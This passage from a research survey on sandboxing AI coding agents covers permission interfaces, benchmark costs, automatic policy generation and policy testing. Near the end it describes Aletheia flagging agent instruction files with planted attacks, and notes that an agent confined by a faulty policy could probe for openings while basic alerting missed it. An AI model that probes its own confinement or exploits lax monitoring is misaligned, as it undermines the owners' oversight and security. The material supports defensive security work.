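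For policies that depend on what a program does, operators can write a function that Sandlock calls while the program runs. This brings back some of the obscurity. In the paper's sample function, starting a program cuts off network access. But if the command mentions the download tool curl, the function returns "audit", which allows the action and flags it, before reaching the line that cuts off access. Such a command keeps its network access if it runs before any other program has started. This may be deliberate, but a reader has to trace the code to notice it.

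### Presets in coding agents

Coding agents offer even shorter policies. A Codex user can choose a preset such as read-only or workspace-write, and Codex turns that choice into rules for bubblewrap or Seatbelt. Workspace-write allows changes to nearly every file in the project, even when the task is to edit only one.

A preset can be too tight as well as too loose. For the network part of their strict policy, Davidovich and colleagues adapted the default list of allowed domains from the web version of Claude Code. Their list had 205 domains, but it included only 9 of the 30 that the benchmark's reference solutions used. It therefore allowed 196 domains that those solutions didn't use and left out 21 that they needed.

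This comparison makes the list look worse than it was. Some of the 196 domains gave agents access to their own AI models, and agents could often download the same software from an allowed site. The missing domains alone made only one of the 89 tasks impossible.

### Excess permission by design

A policy that uses a coarse permission group grants more than the program needs, even if its author makes no mistakes. Arping's seccomp filter allows 9 system calls, but its OpenBSD policy uses the `stdio` group, which allowed 69 when Alhindi and Hallett surveyed it. The surplus is about 60 calls, although the two systems' calls don't match exactly.

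By that count, Pledge did worse than the two Bristol participants who each allowed about 15 unnecessary calls. But many of the calls in `stdio` are harmless, such as reading the clock, whereas the participants' extra calls included the call that starts other programs. A well-designed group can include many permissions that are of little use to an attacker while keeping the dangerous ones under separate names.

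Some programs also need the dangerous groups. isopenbsdsecu.re, a website that assesses OpenBSD's security, lists programs that had broad promises in December 2019. One was cvs, a tool for managing source code. Its policy had 11 promises, including ones for network access, creating files and starting programs, and it set no promises for the programs cvs started.

Simpler interfaces therefore prevent some errors by policy authors but build in looser permissions. The looseness is easier to study because it is the same for every author who chooses a given group, and the system's developers can fix it centrally.

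### How widely developers use these interfaces

In Alhindi and Hallett's 2024 survey of Debian, Fedora, OpenBSD and FreeBSD, 959 of 162,062 packages (0.6%) directly used seccomp, Landlock, Pledge, Unveil or FreeBSD's Capsicum. OpenBSD had the highest rate, at 1.48%, and FreeBSD the lowest, at 0.14%. No package in the survey used Landlock to create a sandbox, but Salaün lists several programs that now do, including the archive tool XZ Utils.

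Pledge and Unveil were much more common in OpenBSD's own software. After a clean installation, 33 of the 36 running processes used at least one of them, while only 5 of Debian's 120 processes used seccomp. The simple interface may have helped, but OpenBSD's developers also deliberately sandboxed their own programs.

In the survey, the server gmid had 549 lines of code for seccomp and 96 for Pledge and Unveil, which gives some indication of the effort each takes. The simpler interface also confined more of gmid. The server starts scripts that may need more permissions than it has. Under seccomp these scripts would inherit its restrictions, so the developer had to leave the process that starts them outside the sandbox. Pledge could restrict that process as well.

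Developers may use only part of a simple interface. Of the 111 OpenBSD packages that used Pledge, only 33 also used Unveil. Without Unveil, a program that promises `rpath` can generally read any file its user can.

Using seccomp to imitate Pledge, as xwallpaper's developer did, combines the disadvantages of both systems. The filter is as loose as the Pledge policy, but the developer has to update its list of system calls when the C library starts using a different one. With Pledge, OpenBSD's developers maintain the groups of calls.

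### Whether authors make fewer mistakes

Neither the survey nor the Sandlock paper measured how often people make mistakes when writing policies with these interfaces. Alhindi and Hallett left open whether developers use the interfaces correctly. Sandlock passed ten checks of whether it allowed or blocked the right actions, but its developers designed those checks. Salaün reports 210 test cases for Landlock, but these test the kernel's code, not the policies people write.

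The closest evidence found so far is FBAC-LSM's trial, in which participants produced enforced policies more often when they chose named groups in FBAC-LSM than when they used SELinux or AppArmor. FBAC-LSM also had a graphical tool and safer defaults, so we can't use the trial to estimate how often policy authors would make mistakes with Pledge or Landlock.

A fair test of simpler interfaces would have to look for new kinds of error as well as old ones. Developers who no longer list system calls might leave a right out of Landlock's handled list, forget to restrict the programs their own program starts, or ignore a failed call to Pledge.

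### What strict policies cost

Even a policy without mistakes can make an agent less useful. Davidovich and colleagues measured this with Boundary-Bench, which varies three things: network access, file access and privileges. Each can be open, restricted or locked. That gives 27 combinations, of which they tested three. These are the average results for 12 agents on the 82 tasks that had a solution under the strictest policy:

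| | Control | Non-root | NIST-derived high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Open | Open | Listed domains only |
| Files | Writable | No added limits | Read-only outside a few folders |
| Privileges | Administrator | Ordinary user | Ordinary user, with further limits |
| Tasks solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Runs that timed out | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |

Removing administrator privileges accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 percentage points lost, and the much stricter final policy accounted for only the remaining 1.8. People whose agents already run under an ordinary account may therefore be able to add network and file limits without losing much more.

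The financial cost was less even across tasks. For the 32 tasks whose reference solutions broke under the strict policy, removing administrator privileges raised the average cost to 1.75 times the control level, and the full policy raised it to 2.59 times. For the 50 tasks whose solutions still worked, the full policy raised the average cost to 1.14 times the control level.

The strictest policy also affected the agents differently. Grok 4.5's cost rose from about $0.52 per task under the control policy to about $1.39 under the strictest, and its success rate across all 89 tasks fell from 82.0% to 74.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose by only about two cents per task, but its success rate fell more, from 71.9% to 53.9%.

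To find out what the money was spent on, the researchers ran Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strict policy. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, though success on one stayed at about 84%. Almost all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it.

These results come from one benchmark with three runs per task in the main comparison, so small differences between agents mean little. The study measured the burden the policies imposed but did not measure how much protection they gave. Even the strictest policy let agents read any file that an ordinary user of the machine could, so it would do little to protect private files except by limiting where an agent could send them.

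This drawback matters because owners can loosen a policy or switch it off. Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether owners do this, but many administrators in the earlier access studies loosened their policies, and Cursor's staff suggested switching off the sandbox.

Coarse interfaces can make this worse because the next setting up may allow much more than the task needs. If a task fails because the agent can't reach one website, adding that site to a list creates little excess permission. But if the only choices are no network and full network, the owner has to open the whole internet. In Boundary-Bench, agents hit network limits most often. Under the strictest policy, 500 of the 2,051 runs with complete records included a blocked connection, while 283 hit a privilege limit and 158 hit a file limit.

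## Generating and testing policies automatically

Even with a simple interface, somebody has to decide which files, hosts and commands an agent may use. Software can do part of this by deriving a policy from evidence of what the task needs. That evidence may be the program's code, a recording of the program running, or a task description that a language model can read.

### Reading the program's code

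DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues (2020), in *sysfilter*, present a tool that derives a system call filter from a finished program, without needing its source code:

1. It collects the program and every library the program loads.
2. Starting where the program starts, it traces which functions can call which others.
3. In each function that the program can reach, it finds the instructions that make system calls and works out which calls they are.
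4. It turns the list into a seccomp filter and attaches the filter to the program.

The researchers analysed about 30,000 Debian programs. The median program could make 90 of the 347 system calls that Linux offered at the time, and no program could make more than 215. A filter for the median program would therefore block about three quarters of the calls. The researchers also ran about 38,500 tests on 411 filtered programs, and none failed.

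*Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar tool called Chestnut, which works from either the source code or the finished program. On 18 programs, filters generated from source code blocked an average of 302 of 349 system calls (86.5%), and those generated from the finished program blocked 288 (82.5%). Ten of the 18 were tiny utilities, which raised the average.

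They also measured how loose the filters were, by running the programs and counting the calls they made:

| | Calls sysfilter allows | Calls Chestnut allows, from source | Calls made in Chestnut's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx (a web server) | 128 | 105 | 48 |
| Redis (a database server) | 103 | 85 | 35 |

More than half of the calls that Chestnut allowed in these two programs never occurred in the tests. Some may still be necessary, since the tests for Redis ran only 77% of its lines of code. The two tools' totals are not quite comparable, because sysfilter includes the calls a program makes while starting up.

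Code analysis allows too much mainly because programs often choose which function to call while they are running. The tool can't predict the choice, so it has to allow for many functions that the program may never call. Chestnut considers only functions that take the same kinds of input. But the functions for reading and writing take the same kinds of input, so a program that needs only one of them is allowed to use both.

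The tools can also allow too little. When Chestnut analyzed the compiled program of the database sqlite3, it missed 13 calls that sqlite3 used, which Canella and colleagues attribute to gaps in their prototype. They also ran sysfilter on a build of Redis that the tool was not designed to handle. In its default mode, sysfilter found only 12 calls, although Redis used 35.

Many attacks use common calls, so blocking three quarters of the calls does not block three quarters of attacks. For 23 known Linux kernel flaws, DeMarinis and colleagues found that between 0.09% and 64% of the filtered programs could still make the calls involved, depending on the flaw. Chestnut's source-based filters fully blocked about 84% of 175 known kernel flaws for the small utilities, but 38% for the larger programs.

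### Recording the program's runs

Learning mode has the opposite weakness, since a recording omits anything the program did not do during the recording. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the missing operations can be ordinary ones. Redis makes extra system calls to save data to disk once clients start writing to it, and others when they write in bulk. A filter built from a recording of Redis starting up and sitting idle would stop it from saving its data.

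One tool runs each container many times with different startup options and workloads. For 15 popular containers, this revealed an average of 16.5% more system calls. For calls that still appeared in only a few runs, the operator scores how dangerous each call is and how much the application depends on it, and the tool weighs the two scores. The operator still has to decide how much risk to accept to allow a rare operation.

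Newer tools adjust the filter as the program runs. SysComb, built by Rossi and colleagues, detects which state a program is in and switches to a filter for that state, so a call the program needs in one state can be blocked in others. But *From Hypervisor to Container*, a 2026 survey of cloud security, concludes that every method still has to balance making filters strict against breaking applications.

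### Why an agent has no fixed program to analyse

All these tools can generate a policy only for a program that already exists. sysfilter could analyse a coding agent's harness, but the harness runs whatever commands the model writes. Even for ordinary software, sysfilter could resolve only about 30% of the values that specify which program to launch next. DeMarinis and colleagues also excluded tests in which an application ran arbitrary outside programs, which is much of what a coding agent does.

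The survey also lists interpreted languages, such as Python, as a weakness of code analysis. When an agent writes and runs a Python script, the program Linux runs is the Python interpreter, which must be able to do anything a script might require. Kang and colleagues excluded general-purpose containers for Python and Ubuntu because they considered it infeasible to tighten them without knowing the workload. The earlier Inspect example uses this kind of Python container.

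Programs inherit the filter of the program that starts them, and that filter may also block system calls they need. Two git commands failed for this reason under Chestnut's first filters.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that an ordinary application has a developer who can set its policy, but an agent may have only a user who types a task and knows nothing about security.

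### Asking a language model

A model can also generate a policy from the task description. In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), a model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and other trusted information, and ordinary code enforces it. *Progent* (2025) also lets a model revise the policy while the agent works. *Progent* automatically accepts changes that narrow the policy but requires approval for changes that widen it. In both systems, the policy depends on the model understanding what the task needs.

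*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* measured how often models get this wrong. It used 100 tasks from an invented company, with 15 possible permissions, such as reading the database or emailing outsiders. These are the shares of tasks with at least one error of each kind:

| | Unneeded permission granted | Needed permission withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
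| A much smaller model trained on 500 similar tasks | 23% | 21% |

The researcher decided in advance that a deployable system must withhold needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of what it grants must be necessary, averaged across the permissions. Neither model met this standard at any setting tested.

An imperfect policy can still be much better than none. Limits based on the user's department alone removed 27.9% of the available permissions, weighted by risk. Adding the smaller model raised this to 84.4%, but that figure includes needed permissions removed by mistake.

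Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so stronger models may do better, but they do not seem to have solved the problem. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* presents AuthBench, a set of 120 tasks on which frontier models made both kinds of error.

Training might help agents use only the access each task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* trained a small model to do this. The share of attempts it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and errors involving excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These results come from one selected training run. They also describe the agent's behavior, so the sandbox would still need a policy for the remaining errors.

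Translating a policy into a formal language can introduce more errors. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* tested a Claude model on translating 372 access requirements from English into Rego, a general-purpose policy language. With a single prompt, the model produced a fully correct policy for 15.3% of the requirements. A system that broke each requirement into parts and checked the result did so for 50.3%.

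The 15.3% understates the quality of the model's policies, because the single prompt produced a policy for only 77 of the requirements. Of those 77 policies, 74.0% passed every check, compared with 90.9% for the longer process. The 62.5% error rate mentioned earlier for rules denying access is based on only eight policies, five of which had errors.

Some of the errors would be hard to notice because the policy would still load and everyone who should have access would have it. For example, a rule for "the assigned nurse" could become a rule for every nurse, or a condition such as "for their team" could disappear.

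*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar approach on 228 real software projects. One set of models wrote policies from each project's code, comments and documentation, and a different set wrote test requests with the expected answers.

| | Agreement between policies and expected answers |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2% to 99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0% to 86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3% to 80.2% |

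OpenFGA bases access on relationships such as ownership, while Rego lets authors write logical rules about almost any data. The results therefore fit the idea that more expressive languages lead to more errors. But each language had its own set of projects, and the Rego projects may have had more complicated requirements.

The expected answers were not always right either. Human reviewers confirmed between 91.5% and 96.9% of a sample of 390. Mostofa and colleagues point out that the policy and the tests draw on the same evidence, so a policy could pass tests that contain the same misreading.

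Depending on the language, 40.6% to 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed validation by the language's official tool, so they are a weak baseline for comparison. After automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of the model-written policies passed. A policy that fails validation isn't necessarily too permissive, since it may not load at all.

Models can do better when they have records of past decisions. In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a model proposed rules from access logs generated by nine known rules. Over five runs on general IT data, it recovered an average of 91% of the rules and allowed 0.3% of the requests it should have refused. An older method recovered 54% and wrongly allowed 9.3%. In one run, the model chose a rule that was too broad because the log fitted that rule and the correct one equally well, a problem that a better model would also have had.

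Most of these studies tested permissions within a company or an application, so their error rates may not apply to AppArmor or Seatbelt profiles.

### Testing a finished policy

*ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a policy can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. The most direct way to check a policy is to try the actions it should allow and the ones it should block.

Take the earlier requirement, in which an agent reads one project folder, appends to one log and connects to one host. A tester could place a dummy file outside the project, set up a second server of their own, and try the following:

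| Attempt | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Works | A missing permission |
| Add a line to the log | Works | A missing permission |
| Connect to the permitted host | Works | A missing permission, or a host that has moved |
| Create a file in the project | Fails | An excess permission |
| Overwrite the log's first line | Fails | A language that can't separate appending from writing |
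| Read the dummy file with a shell command | Fails | A file rule that is too broad |
| Read it from a program that the agent starts | Fails | Limits that child processes don't inherit |
| Read it with the agent's built-in reading tool | Fails | A harness rule that doesn't match the sandbox's |
| Connect to the tester's server, by name and by numeric address | Fails | A network rule that nothing enforces |

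The tester should then repeat the attempts with the sandbox off, and all of them should succeed. If the dummy file can't be read even then, perhaps because its path is misspelled, the failed read inside the sandbox doesn't show that the policy blocked it. The comparison also shows whether the policy is being enforced, because an unenforced policy would give the same results as no sandbox.

For the network test, the tester should check the second server's log as well as the error message inside the sandbox, because a connection might go out even if the reply never gets back.

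The tests need repeating because updates to the kernel or the agent can change what a policy does. Replaying known solutions under the policy, as Davidovich and colleagues did, checks for missing permissions more realistically than trying operations one at a time.

Testing only a short list of forbidden actions will miss most openings. Suppose a policy should block 1,000 operations but mistakenly allows 16 of them. A tester who tries 20 of the 1,000 at random has about a 28% chance of finding at least one mistake. Testers can improve on random selection by choosing the actions that would do the most harm.

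*ToolGuardian* recommends several further checks, including scenarios written by someone other than the policy's author and mutation tests. In a mutation test, the tester damages the policy, for example by widening a file rule from one folder to the whole disk, and checks whether any test fails. If every test still passes, the tests would also have missed that mistake in the original policy.

### Removing one permission at a time

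These tests compare a policy with what its author intended, but the author may have intended to allow something that the task doesn't need. As mentioned earlier, Shi and colleagues look for such permissions by rerunning a task without them. Their tool, Aletheia, tests the instruction files that coding agents read in five steps:

1. A language model translates the file's instructions into typed permissions. Each one combines an operation with a suitable resource, so permission to connect has to name a network address and can't name a file.
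2. Aletheia builds a full sandbox, which allows everything that the file requests as well as a fixed baseline for the task.
3. For each requested permission, it builds another sandbox that leaves out only that permission, and checks that the agent's total access has shrunk.
4. It runs the agent on the same task in every sandbox, restoring the project to its original state each time. The agent still reads the full instruction file, including the request that one of the sandboxes will block.
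5. It applies the same functional tests to each result, and flags the file if the work passes both with and without one of the permissions.

A file that requests n permissions takes n + 1 runs. In the earlier renaming example, the unrelated upload needed three permissions, so Aletheia would run the agent four times.

Aletheia flagged all 314 files that contained planted attacks and 3 of 85 benign ones (3.5%). Shi and colleagues report that testing a benign file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

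The perfect detection rate is partly due to the choice of task. Every test used the same small renaming job, which needs so little access that almost any additional request will look unnecessary. Publishing a new version of a program would be a harder test because it legitimately needs credentials and a network connection.

For the same reason, we might expect more false alarms, since benign files often request tools that a renaming job does not use. There may have been so few because Aletheia never flags access that the baseline already includes, so a narrower baseline might raise the false-alarm rate. With only 85 benign files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

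The method has several blind spots:

- It removes permissions singly. If a file requests two editing tools and either would do, Aletheia will find each one unnecessary, although the agent needs one of them.
- It can't judge a request that duplicates another.
- A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have failed for another reason.
- A permission that one task doesn't need may be essential for the next, so a flagged file is not necessarily malicious.
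- If the model in step 1 overlooks a request, Aletheia never tests it.

Aletheia also can't detect harm that requires no extra access. For example, an instruction to add faulty code to a file that the agent already has to edit would create no extra access to remove.

### Searching a cloud system for misconfigurations

Removing permissions one at a time is practical for a short instruction file. A cloud system has far more rules, spread over many services, and an opening may depend on several of them together. For the case study *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI's staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a separate test copy of its own research platform. They assumed an attacker who began with an ordinary researcher's access, and tried three approaches:

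| | What the model did | What it found | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Read the platform's source code as a security reviewer | The most reports rated high or critical, many of them exaggerated or unusable in practice | Least to set up, but the most overall |
| Automated probing | Worked alone in the live test system, trying to reach data that a researcher should not see | A serious flaw in how the system separated its users | More setup, to build the exercise in Inspect |
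| Guided testing | Worked with a security researcher, who approved each action and followed up the best leads | The same flaw | The most setup, and a specialist throughout |

The flaw let an ordinary user gain further privileges and reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in usage fees, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in such fees. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

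Those sums leave out staff time, which AISI does not quantify. Code review placed the heaviest demand on staff time because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. Some reports described risks that another part of the system already prevented, and others described compromises AISI had made deliberately. A model that reads only the code may be unable to tell a deliberate compromise from a misconfiguration.

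The two approaches that used the live system gave more conclusive results because the model had to show that an opening worked. But an unsuccessful search would not have proved that the system was safe. AISI does not report how many flaws each approach found or missed, so we can't tell from the study what share of misconfigurations such a search will catch.

An agent confined by a faulty policy could run the same kind of search, and its owner might not notice. AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the automated agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.
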